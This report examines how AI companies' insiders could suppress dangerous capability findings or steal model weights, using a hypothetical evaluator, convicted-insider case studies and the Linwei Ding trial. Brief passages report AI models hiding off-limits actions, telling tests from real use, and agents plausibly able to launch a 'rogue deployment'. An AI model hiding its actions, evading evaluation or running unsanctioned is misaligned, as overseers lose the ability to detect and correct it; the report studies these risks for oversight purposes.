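# Insider Concealment of Dangerous Findings at AI Companies

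## How a dangerous finding travels through an AI company, and where it can be hidden

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, and the people who run those tests learn the results before anyone else. These people are insiders, meaning they have authorized access to an organization's systems, as employees and contractors do. They could commit two kinds of misconduct. Suppression is keeping a safety-relevant finding from people who are entitled to it or need it to make a decision. Diversion is copying or moving trade secrets or model weights to someone not authorized to have them. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its safeguards.

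*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes the US government's definition of insider risk, which is wider than this. The definition covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes careless employees as well as spies, whereas suppression and diversion are both deliberate.

A test result matters partly because of what a company has promised to do about it. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, a set of rules on which test results require which safeguards. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under such rules a bad result can delay a launch or require months of security work, so some people inside the company have a reason to wish the result didn't exist.

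### An invented example

The following case is invented. A company has trained a new model and has not released it, though several hundred of its engineers already write code with it. This is internal use, a company's own use of a model, often before or without public release. One evaluator at the company carries out dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. She works on a version of the model without the usual safeguards, so that refusals don't mask what it can do. (Anthropic does the same with what it calls "helpful only" versions, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview.)

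Her test has forty tasks involved in planning a biological attack. The team agreed beforehand that useful help on ten or more would count as a warning under the company's safety framework. On a Tuesday evening, the model gives useful help on thirteen.

At this point the finding exists only in a folder of transcripts that one person has read. She can stop it from going further by telling nobody. An engineer who maintains the test servers might notice that a test ran, but probably wouldn't see the results.

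Two biologists then grade the answers, and one of them thinks that four of the thirteen only repeat textbook material, which would leave nine, just under the threshold. The biologist may well be right. Whoever leads the analysis chooses which number to pass on, and concealment seems hardest to tell from judgment at this step. Real evaluations also depend on judgment. Mythos Preview did so well on many of the tests with objective scores that Anthropic could no longer learn much from them, so the company relied instead on noisy trends and on the impressions of its own staff, which it calls "inherently subjective". Late in the process, it also found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

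The evaluator's manager turns the analysis into an internal report. The manager could reduce the thirteen answers to a footnote, or ask for a repeat of the test that won't finish until after the launch. Some companies have procedures that make this harder. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, subject experts draft a risk report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The report and the criticism go first to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. After those two make their decision, the same material goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. If a manager softened the report, any critic who had seen the original result could point out the change.

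A handful of people make the safety decision itself. At Anthropic, they are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In the invented company, the executives might decide to go ahead despite the thirteen answers. That could be a terrible decision, but they suppress the finding only if they keep it from the board.

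It matters a good deal who stands between the evaluator and these people, and outsiders can find that hard to establish. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), from the news site TNW, reports that OpenAI denied this to the site and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. By that account, findings from all three areas go to one person.

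The last step is disclosure to the public or to regulators, which laws in California, New York and the EU now partly require. Executives, lawyers and press staff can stop the finding here, or word it so blandly that no reader would notice it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits the company to publishing its findings with each frontier model release, but that commitment alone would not require it to disclose anything about a model it kept for itself.

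On 7 August 2026, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, about an unreleased model called Astra. After tests over the previous few days, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, reported that the company had gathered more evidence and now believed the model did reach that level. So a finding can become public within days of the test when the company's leadership wants it to, but nobody outside the companies can count the findings that are never made public.

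### Four acts, and what resembles them

The example has room for four different kinds of misconduct:

- The evaluator reads the thirteen answers and tells nobody. She is hiding a finding from her employer.
- She reports them, and her team or her manager keeps them out of what the executives read. The executives then decide in good faith on a false picture.
- The executives know everything, and the company tells regulators and the public that its tests found nothing of concern.
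- Someone with access copies the model's weights and passes them to a rival, a government or a criminal group.

These cases are worth separating because a control that works against one can be useless against another. A second reader of the transcripts would catch the silent evaluator but wouldn't stop the company from lying to its regulator, since that reader works for the company. When the company hides the finding, the evaluator, who is the threat when she stays silent, may be the only person who can tell the regulator the truth. Diversion need not involve hiding a finding. A finding may even prompt it, because a thief can judge a model's value from a result that shows how dangerous it is.

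Plenty of honest conduct looks like one of the four from outside. Justified secrecy is the most common case. The thirteen transcripts would help anyone who wanted to build the weapon, so no responsible company would publish them. To tell justified secrecy from concealment, it helps to check whether the people who must decide have the finding, and whether outsiders can at least learn that something is missing. Anthropic reserves the right to redact parts of its public risk reports on several grounds, including legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, but commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. An outside assessor can also tell readers whether the redactions matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the AI agents in use inside four companies in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted,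 the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, so a reader who trusts METR can accept the gaps.

A biologist who counts nine where the evaluator counts thirteen may simply disagree. The disagreement becomes suppression when someone uses the lower number to hide the higher one. If both numbers reach the executives, with the reasons for each, nobody has hidden anything, even if the executives believe the wrong number. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the reports that companies write about their internal models, similarly recommends that companies state the strongest arguments against their own safety conclusions and explain what they leave out, because a reader can't otherwise tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the work.

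When a danger comes to light only after release, the evaluator may have missed it rather than hidden it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected in testing.

A mistake does the most harm when it involves a whistleblower, a person who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organization. Suppose the manager buries the result and the evaluator copies the thirteen transcripts to send to a regulator. This may look like the start of a theft to the company's security team, because an employee is taking sensitive files out of the building at an odd hour for a recipient the company didn't approve. The logs don't record her motive, but they do show what she took, which is probably the best single clue, since nobody needs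 a model's weights to prove that a test result existed. The recipient is another clue. This problem will grow as monitoring increases. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders". Such a system could flag the evaluator as readily as a thief, and a person would have to tell them apart.

### Means, motive and opportunity

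Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders under three headings borrowed from METR: means, motive and opportunity. Means is whether the person has the technical ability to do the harm, and to do it covertly. Motive is whether the person is inclined to do it. Opportunity is whether the person could get the chance to do it undetected, given the company's access controls, permissions and monitoring. Britain's National Protective Security Authority uses nearly the same categories, treating capability, opportunity and motivation as necessary precursors of a malicious act, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). If all three are necessary, removing any one prevents the act. In practice a company can rarely be sure that it has removed one, so the guide asks for evidence on all three.

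In the guide, an insider's means are the person's own skills and resources plus whatever the internal model adds. A company can therefore argue that its model is safe to use in-house by showing that it gives staff little help beyond what public models already give. According to the guide, this kind of argument will probably weaken as models improve, while arguments from opportunity should hold up better if the company keeps attacking its own controls to test them. On motive, the guide concedes that even world-class personnel security can't exclude a foreign agent.

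They wrote this with misuse, theft and malicious modification of models in mind. Their list of harms includes sabotage of safety research, but a withheld test result fits there only loosely, and the three headings apply differently to suppression. It requires almost no means. The evaluator needs no special skill to stay silent, and her manager needs only to edit a document, so it is not reassuring that the model gives them little extra help. Motives are also more common. Most employees would never consider stealing weights for a foreign government, but someone who withholds a bad result may simply want a project to survive or be afraid of raising a false alarm. The fear for the project is realistic. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days after the company published the Astra finding, a significant number of the model's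 training and evaluation jobs were still on hold.

Preventing suppression therefore depends mainly on limiting opportunity. In the example, the chance to hide the finding depends almost entirely on whether a second person saw the thirteen answers on that Tuesday evening, or would have seen them by Wednesday. Means matter more for diversion, because a company can lock up its weights and getting them out may take real skill. A model that is good at breaking into computers adds to an insider's means.

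### Why internal use matters

While a model is in internal use, the company's own people are often the only ones who could report a danger. Mythos Preview is a clear recent example. Anthropic was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use it, which it had never done before, to gain assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. It opened an early version to staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, so for six weeks the public had no system card to read. In testing, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance.

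Six weeks is not long by past standards. Delaney and colleagues point out that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. But models can now do more during that time, and the systems they can affect have changed. Internal models and the staff who use them often have access to training systems, safety tests and model weights. The guide's definition of internal use includes both unreleased models and in-house versions of public ones with extra abilities, wider access or weaker filters, so releasing a model doesn't end the problem.

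The Mythos case also suggests that a dangerous finding may not start with an evaluator, as it does in the invented example. Anthropic reports rare cases in which its models took actions that were clearly off limits, and rarer ones in which they seemed to hide what they had done. *Anthropic built Claude Mythos and said no one is ready for it*, from the newsletter Ninzaverse, quotes Anthropic's admission in the system card that it did not know how much risk this behavior posed when it first used early versions internally. The article adds that the problem surfaced in real use after the company's evaluations had missed it. If so, the first person to hold a dangerous finding may be any engineer using the model, with no test plan and no duty to write a report.

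After a public launch, thousands of outsiders probe a model and have a fair chance of finding a result that someone suppressed. A model that stays inside the company never gets that check. Anthropic decided against releasing Mythos Preview generally and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. The guide predicts that more companies will hold back models that speed up AI research, to avoid helping competitors.

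Outside assessors can fill part of the gap. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that the AI agents working there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was taking in assessors from METR and three other organizations, also as a pilot.

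Company rules on internal models also have gaps. Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. Because the 30 days start at the determination rather than at first use, anyone who delays the determination also delays publication. The rule covers only risks from misaligned models and from automated research, so thirteen useful answers about a biological weapon would not by themselves start the 30-day period.

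## What case files on convicted insiders show about motives and warning signs

Most of the evidence about insiders' motives comes from court records. For decades, researchers working for or with the US government have collected these records on saboteurs, thieves, fraudsters and spies, and coded each case for why the person acted, what had happened beforehand and who had noticed. The collections predate today's advanced AI models, and none has a category for hiding a test result, so the findings need some adapting before an AI company can use them.

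### Sabotage, theft and fraud

CERT, a security program at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps the largest of these collections. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) gives figures from it on roughly 1,100 insiders. The researchers counted only people who acted maliciously in the United States, in cases of fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property or misuse with public information available. They left out cases that ended in dismissal or an out-of-court settlement, and most of the remaining cases came from federal criminal courts.

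About 61% of these insiders had no known accomplice. Another 238 (21%) worked with someone outside the organization and 128 (11.5%) with a fellow insider; 67 did both. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders (14%). The 128 cases involving a fellow insider count against two-person authorization, the rule that a sensitive action needs a second person's approval. Their share could well rise under such a rule, because an offender would then need a willing colleague.

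Only 51 of them, fewer than 5%, showed signs of being disgruntled. That is hard to reconcile with an older US Secret Service and CERT study of sabotage, *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005). It examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which an insider set out to harm an organization or a person through the organization's computers. Of those insiders, 85% held a grievance, and revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the incidents.

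Much of the gap comes from differences in the type of act. Keeney and colleagues excluded incidents whose main aim was money or theft, and 34 of the 51 disgruntled insiders in the CERT figures were saboteurs too. The sources also differed. For the 2005 study, Keeney's team read investigative files, interviewed investigators and company representatives, and answered several hundred questions about each case. The 5% comes from a collection that relies on public records, where a grudge appears only if somebody wrote it down, so it is probably too low.

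Many claims about warning signs come from the 2005 study. In 92% of its cases, a specific event or series of events had set off the insider, most often losing the job. Before the incident, 80% had drawn attention through behavior such as lateness, arguments or poor work. In 31% of cases someone else, usually a coworker, knew about the insider's plans or activities. In 26% of cases the insider could attack after leaving because the employer had never shut off the account. This last finding is the most practical because acting on it doesn't require judging anyone's character.

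In *Insider Threat or Insider Risk*, a CERT presentation, Theis (2020) says that theft of intellectual property is usually motivated by business advantage, fraud by financial need, and sabotage by a perceived injustice. Warning signs of fraud tend to include debts or living beyond one's means. People who steal intellectual property often have announced that they are leaving, try to get information outside their role, or work at unusual hours. Theis adds that in the CERT cases, behavioral signs were available before technical ones, so a company that relies only on its logs may not learn of a theft until after it has happened.

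The cases most similar to the diversion of model weights are probably those in Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013), in *Spotlight On*. They searched the CERT database, which then held more than 700 cases, and found 29 insiders who had used computers to steal intellectual property from an organization in the United States to benefit one abroad. More than 70% of these insiders were scientists or engineers, compared with 21% in thefts that benefited a domestic organization. Most stole while still employed but shortly before resigning or taking another position. Where the method is known, they copied files, emailed them out or carried documents from the building, and none used malicious code or exploited a technical flaw. Of the 29, 27 tried to conceal the theft.

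One senior research engineer in this group gave a lecture in his country of birth and came home with an offer of consulting work from a foreign organization. Over more than five years, the organization paid him over $150,000 for his employer's trade secrets. The employer found out only because it happened to interview a job applicant who had worked for that organization.

### Why Americans have spied

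Espionage has the longest record. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 people from a database that the US Defense Department's personnel security researchers maintain. Most were convicted of espionage or a related offense. The database also includes people who defected, died or received immunity before a trial, if there was clear evidence against them. Herbig groups them by when they began spying. Coders judged each person's strongest motive from public sources.

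| Strongest motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (63%) | 25 (37%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (35%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (17%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) |
| Ingratiation | 5 (7%) | 7 (9%) | 7 (10%) |
| Coercion | 5 (7%) | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |

"Divided loyalties", which means putting another country or cause before the United States, now rivals money as the main motive. Money was still at least part of the motive for 37 of the 67 most recent spies. (The 28% in Herbig's summary is money's share of all the motives coded, and these spies had two each on average.) The wish for recognition grew fastest, from 2 people in the earliest group to 18 in the latest. Herbig describes it as ambition for a better job, or the satisfaction of advising someone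 important.

Part of the shift comes from a change in the kinds of cases counted. The recent group includes more people who leaked to the press, broke export controls or stole trade secrets, and classic espionage fell from about 95% of cases to 78%. The group is also small enough that a few cases can change the percentages a lot. In an earlier edition of the research, quoted by Schouten (2019) in *NC3 Insider Threats*, 7% of those who began between 1990 and 2007 spied for money alone and 57% from divided loyalties. In the 2017 edition, 22 of the recent spies had a single motive, which was money for 32% of them and divided loyalties for 41%.

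The label "money" can also hide other motives. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied to pay off $50,000 of debt, later said he had wanted the money "because of what it said about me", which was that he wasn't a failure. Herbig warns that offenders tend to view their past intentions generously, and that for some of them their own account is the only evidence of motive.

### The critical path

Many people need money or resent a manager and never harm anyone, so a list of motives explains little. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article by Shaw and Sellers in the CIA's journal, proposed that risk accumulates in four steps that follow a roughly fixed order.

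The path begins with what a person brings to the job: a disorder that affects judgment, trouble getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, or contacts with an adversary. John Walker, a Navy radioman who spied for 20 years, had burgled a gas station in 1955, and a judge let him choose between jail and enlistment. Stressors come next, and may be personal, professional or financial. Thomas Dolce, an Army employee convicted of espionage, lost his mother suddenly and about a year later learned that his wife had cancer. He did most of his spying in the three years before his wife died.

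Under pressure, such a person starts to behave in ways that colleagues can see. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst who spied for Israel, threatened to sue his supervisor and told dramatic lies about kidnapping and torture. The outcome depends partly on the organization, which may ignore the behavior or respond so clumsily that it makes things worse. One company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and he blamed the humiliating way its security staff had treated him. Shaw and Sellers stress that very few employees go through all four steps, and that a good response can stop a person from going further.

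The model is plausible, and security staff like it. It is much less clear whether it predicts anything, because its designers built it from the cases of known offenders. Some of the supporting figures are also doubtful. Shaw and Sellers write that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure, but in the 2005 study former staff committed 59%, and employers had fired only about half of those.

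Later work has mostly extended the critical pathway model. Shaw, in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, reports that more than 2,000 practitioners have trained in it, and that their feedback led to new categories of stress, such as mergers and the pandemic. Adding categories this easily to fit new cases makes the model hard to refute. Shaw also reports that scores from a 20-minute tool closely match those from a two-hour one, but both tools are based on the same model, so their agreement doesn't show that either can predict who will offend.

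In a pilot study, the model's developers found average risk scores of 14.8 for employees in good standing, 27.0 for those referred for investigation and 51.7 for known offenders. The groups rank in the expected order, but investigators examine an offender's life far more thoroughly than anyone examines an ordinary employee's, so a scorer has more to count in an offender's file. A fair test would score employees first and then wait to see who offends. The developers accept that the model still needs this kind of validation, and Shaw calls it "a useful heuristic", which seems about right.

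Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *I'm Sorry Dave* that many established personnel security practices have little empirical support. They also report that most known insiders turned only after joining. If the same is true of AI companies, checks at hiring will miss most insiders, and the later steps of the path, which an employer can influence, deserve more attention than the first.

### Bruce Ivins

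In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute, sent the letters and acted alone. No court tested that conclusion, because Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. He had maintained his innocence.

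In the department's account of his motive, his life's work appeared destined for failure, he faced growing public criticism for it, and he felt abandoned in his personal life. Money and foreign powers play little part in that account. A panel of nine, most of them psychiatrists, later studied his records under a court order. According to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*, the panel found that he wanted to take revenge on imagined enemies, feel more important and rescue his anthrax research. Schouten, however, writes that nobody has determined his specific motives, and mentions a share in a vaccine patent as another possible motive.

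The warning signs about Ivins went back to at least 1978, when he sought psychiatric treatment for problems that, in the panel's view, should have kept him from getting the clearance he needed to start at the institute in 1980. The Washington Times (2011) reports that he left his illness off medical forms and that officials did not follow up on his troubling behavior. ABC News (2011) quotes the panel as saying that the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record" for anyone who pursued it.

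It seems that nobody was required to look into Ivins's mental illness. The Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004 and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009, according to CBS News. Investigators already suspected him by 2004, but the FBI did not question any of his current or former mental health providers until July 2008. The system therefore relied on Ivins to disclose his own illness. The Army withdrew his access to the anthrax strain in November 2007 because the FBI had raided his house, and to all laboratories in March 2008 because he had broken a safety rule by reporting an accident late. Coworkers are also a weak safeguard. Schouten describes their unwillingness to report one another as a major obstacle to finding dangerous insiders in general.

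These signs are clearer in hindsight than they could have been at the time, and the same investigation shows the risk of reading them too confidently. Before Ivins, suspicion had fallen on Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the institute. Numerous people contacted the FBI about him. He had had access to the same strain, he seemed to know how an attack by mail would work, and in 2001 he had filled several prescriptions for the antibiotic that treats inhaled anthrax. The Justice Department now excludes him entirely. He never had access to the rooms where the institute kept the relevant spores, and he had a persistent infection that would explain the antibiotic. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the members of the behavioral panel reject the idea that there is a profile of a bioterrorist.

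The case against Ivins rested heavily on genetics. The Justice Department says that investigators "conclusively determined" that the spores in the letters came from RMR-1029, a batch he had created and maintained. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that a National Research Council committee reviewed the science and found that the FBI had identified the strain correctly, but that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan (2011), in *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11*, summarize the finding more bluntly, saying that the FBI had overstated the evidence linking the batch to the letters.

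The committee did not clear Ivins either. According to the Academies' announcement, *Review of Scientific Approaches Used* (2011), it took no position on anyone's guilt, and its vice chair said newer sequencing methods could have strengthened or weakened the link. The FBI welcomed the review and maintained that microbial forensics had been significant in solving the case.

The Ivins file is weaker evidence about motive than a conviction would be. It is better evidence about employers because, whether or not he mailed the letters, the Army cleared him to work with anthrax without looking into a psychiatric history it could have found.

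### Who is missing from the files

The CERT figures include an insider only if someone noticed the act, the authorities heard of it, prosecutors brought a case, and the case left a public record without ending in dismissal or a settlement. Many cases fail to meet one of these conditions. Keeney and colleagues list some reasons companies don't report incidents: too little damage to justify a prosecution, too little evidence, and fear of bad publicity.

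The cases missing from these files probably differ from those included. Sabotage is hard to overlook, and in 63% of the 2005 incidents someone noticed because of irregularities in information or a system. Copying a file is easier to miss because the original stays in place. The case files may therefore overrepresent angry and careless people relative to calm and careful ones.

Omissions hardly appear in these collections. Copying a trade secret happens on a particular date and may leave a log entry, but when someone leaves a result out of a report, a prosecutor may have nothing to charge unless a law required the disclosure, and the people who needed the result don't know that it exists. The near absence of suppression from these collections is therefore not evidence of how common it is.

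The evidence for these warning signs also lacks a comparison group. Four in five saboteurs had shown worrying behavior at work, but Keeney and colleagues did not measure how many of their harmless coworkers had also been late, argued or done poor work. Wilder (2017), in *Why Spy Now?*, lists traits that psychologists consistently find in spies, such as narcissism and immaturity, but notes that a great many people who never do anything wrong have some of them too. Because offenders are rare, most people who show even a fairly accurate warning sign will be innocent.

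### Why the data don't justify screening by national origin

In 22 of the 29 thefts that Collins and colleagues studied, the insider meant to benefit an organization or government in his or her country of birth. This figure does not justify watching foreign-born staff, because it describes only people who stole. An employer would need to know the base rate, which is the share of all foreign-born employees who steal. Calculating it requires a count of the foreign-born employees who stole nothing, which the study does not include.

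The result is also unsurprising given how the researchers chose their cases. They looked only for thefts that benefited someone abroad, and people who want a foreign partner will usually look in a country where they know the language and have contacts. An American who took the same secrets to a domestic competitor could not appear among the 29. Most of the insiders were scientists and engineers. If a large share of a company's engineers come from abroad, a large share of any thieves among them will too, even if engineers from abroad are as honest as their colleagues.

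Herbig's figures support the same conclusion. Of the 67 people who began spying after 1990, 23 were naturalized citizens, out of many millions of naturalized Americans over 26 years. The other 44 were born in the United States, so a screen based on origin would have missed two-thirds of the group. Of the 30 whose motives included divided loyalties, 13 were born in the United States, and Herbig cautions against attributing the rise of that motive to naturalized citizens alone. Charging decisions also affect the figures. Since 2001, prosecutors have charged twice as many people with acting as an agent of a foreign power as in any earlier decade, and these charges make people with foreign ties more likely to be counted.

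A company can look at conduct instead, for example by requiring all employees to disclose paid outside work. This rule would have given the research engineer's employer a chance to catch him years earlier.

### What carries over to AI researchers

The case files apply fairly well to diversion. They suggest watching for someone with legitimate access who is about to join or found a competitor, as US prosecutors alleged of the Google engineer Linwei Ding. Plausible motives for taking model weights include business advantage, money, loyalty to another country or cause, and the wish for recognition. High salaries won't remove the financial motive if money matters to people the way it did to Ames.

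The warning signs apply less well to AI companies than the motives do. AI researchers change employers often and many work late, so a resignation or a midnight login is weak evidence by itself. An attempt to get material outside one's own job is a stronger warning sign, and 18 of the 29 thefts that Collins and colleagues studied included such material.

None of these collections records why people suppress findings, so any account of their motives is inference. The most plausible motives are protecting a career and loyalty to a project. If the Justice Department is right about Ivins, a threat to a research program can drive a scientist to do far worse than hide findings, but one disputed case is weak evidence for this.

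Money is a less useful warning sign here than in the espionage files. A spy's money comes from outside, and a sudden improvement in the spy's finances can reveal it. An employee whose shares or bonus depend on a release receives the money through payroll, like everyone else on the team. Because the whole team has this incentive, it doesn't help identify which member might conceal a bad result. It is a better reason not to leave any one of them in sole charge of such a result.

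Coercion has almost disappeared as a motive in Herbig's recent cases. This category covers fear caused by pressure such as blackmail and threats to relatives. It doesn't include the everyday fear of raising a false alarm or of how a manager will react, which is surely far more common.

Ideology could motivate either concealment or disclosure. Someone who believes the world is safer if their company stays ahead of its rivals has a reason to hide a finding that would slow it down, while someone who distrusts the company has a reason to publish the same finding. Many of the spies Herbig studied described their actions as help. Ben-Ami Kadish, an Army engineer who passed documents to Israel, told the judge that he had meant to help Israel without harming the United States. A manager who withholds a result for the good of the company may reason similarly.

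The case files could mislead an AI company most about grievance, which is the typical motive for sabotage. An employee who is angry with the company has more reason to expose a dangerous finding than to hide it, so a monitoring program that searches for disgruntled staff would tend to flag likely whistleblowers and miss a contented project lead who buried the result. Shaw and Sellers' claim that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts" is a poor guide to who will suppress findings, whatever its merits for espionage.

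The last step of the critical path, the organization's poor response, applies best to concealment at AI companies, because employees learn to keep quiet when their organization ignores or punishes people who bring bad news. The stressor may be a launch date that puts pressure on a whole team rather than a crisis in one person's life. If so, how people handle a result is a more useful warning sign than their personalities. For example, someone might propose a new danger threshold after seeing the score.

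## Court cases and leaks involving AI secrets and model weights

Public cases of insiders taking AI secrets are rare. The best documented by far is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. It led to an indictment, an eleven-day trial and several rulings by a judge who closely examined Ding's intent and when he formed it. For most of the other cases, little is public beyond a company's own account.

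### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers, where it trains AI models. The job gave him authorized access to confidential documents about them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such documents to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, though the judge and the department's later statement said he stopped in April.

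Reports of the quantity vary because they count different things. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. They claimed 105 of the documents as trade secrets. The Wire China reports that 2,425 pages allegedly contained such secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the number of pages at more than two thousand.

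The trade secrets concerned Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on another company's graphics chips, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine. They did not include model weights. This limits the harm, because a company with Ding's documents would still have had to buy the chips, build the machine and train a model on it. An expert witness for the defense thought it very implausible that anyone could reproduce even parts of Google's system from the documents.

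The Wire China reports that Ding first talked to a recruiter in China in August 2020, and that the recruiter later put him in touch with six companies, with little success. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and the uploads began the same month. In June, Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. He spent the five months from late October 2022 in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for the company.

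By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was applying to MiraclePlus, a Chinese program that invests in start-ups. Prosecutors say he gave MiraclePlus a false reference in the name of a Google vice president who had never met him. On 24 November he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, and a few days later he sent colleagues a document about Google's computing platform containing the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". His contract with Google barred outside work that competed with its business, and he did not tell Google about either company.

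He resigned on 26 December 2023, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January. Prosecutors charged him with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024, and in February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts.

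### What Google noticed, and when

Google logged file transfers, restricted network access for employees traveling in China, and compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in. These measures did not stop Ding's uploads in 2022 and 2023. Google's security staff testified at the trial that their software records about six million uploads and downloads a day, and that the way Ding copied the material hid it from the tool meant to flag such transfers.

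Google first detected an upload by Ding on 2 December 2023, about 18 months after his first, when he moved more files to a second personal account while in China. According to The Wire China, there were 66 files, some with information about Google employees, which made the security team suspect that he might be changing jobs and planning to recruit colleagues. In a video interview on 8 December, Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted every copy of Google's non-public information, and the investigator closed the case.

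The investigator's call with Ding took place at 9 a.m. in California, or 1 a.m. in Beijing. The investigator later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Google's door records showed his badge being scanned at his building on 4, 6 and 8 December because he had asked a colleague, an intern, to scan it for him. She told the court that he hadn't mentioned raising money for a start-up and that employees often scanned badges for one another. Google had built an alert for this kind of mismatch between badge and login, but nobody at the company flagged it.

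Closing the inquiry was probably Google's worst mistake. Google found the records of Ding's earlier uploads as soon as it searched his network history three weeks later. Those records already existed on 8 December, so the same search that day would presumably have turned up more than a thousand other files. Instead the investigator relied on a signed promise. The Justice Department says Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he must have done it after the interview.

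On or about 29 December, someone outside Google, whose identity is not public, told the company about Ding's pitch in Beijing. Google suspended his access within about an hour, according to The Wire China. MiraclePlus had published a summary of the pitch the day after the event, with a biography highlighting his job at Google, so his second career had been public for more than a month.

Two of the warning signs from the CERT files appeared, but only at least seven months after the main theft. Ding announced his departure on 26 December, and two days later he tried to open a number of internal documents, some of which he had no permission to view. His undisclosed work for Rongshu would have been a much earlier sign. Google's contract already prohibited such work, but the company would have needed some way to check that employees were complying.

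Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They argued that Google had therefore not taken the "reasonable measures" the law requires for information to count as a trade secret. Prosecutors said Google limited access to the trade secrets to employees whose jobs related to them. The jury sided with the prosecutors, but a company could meet this legal minimum and still leave its secrets open to far more people than need them.

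### What the judge's ruling says about motive

Both kinds of charge required prosecutors to prove that Ding had stolen trade secrets. For economic espionage, they also had to prove that he intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, or knew that it would. He did not have to be working for that government. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, had earlier rejected Ding's argument that the law applies only when a foreign state sponsors or coordinates the theft, according to Courthouse News. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* therefore misleads a little by attributing the later acquittal to a failure to prove that he was "working for China".

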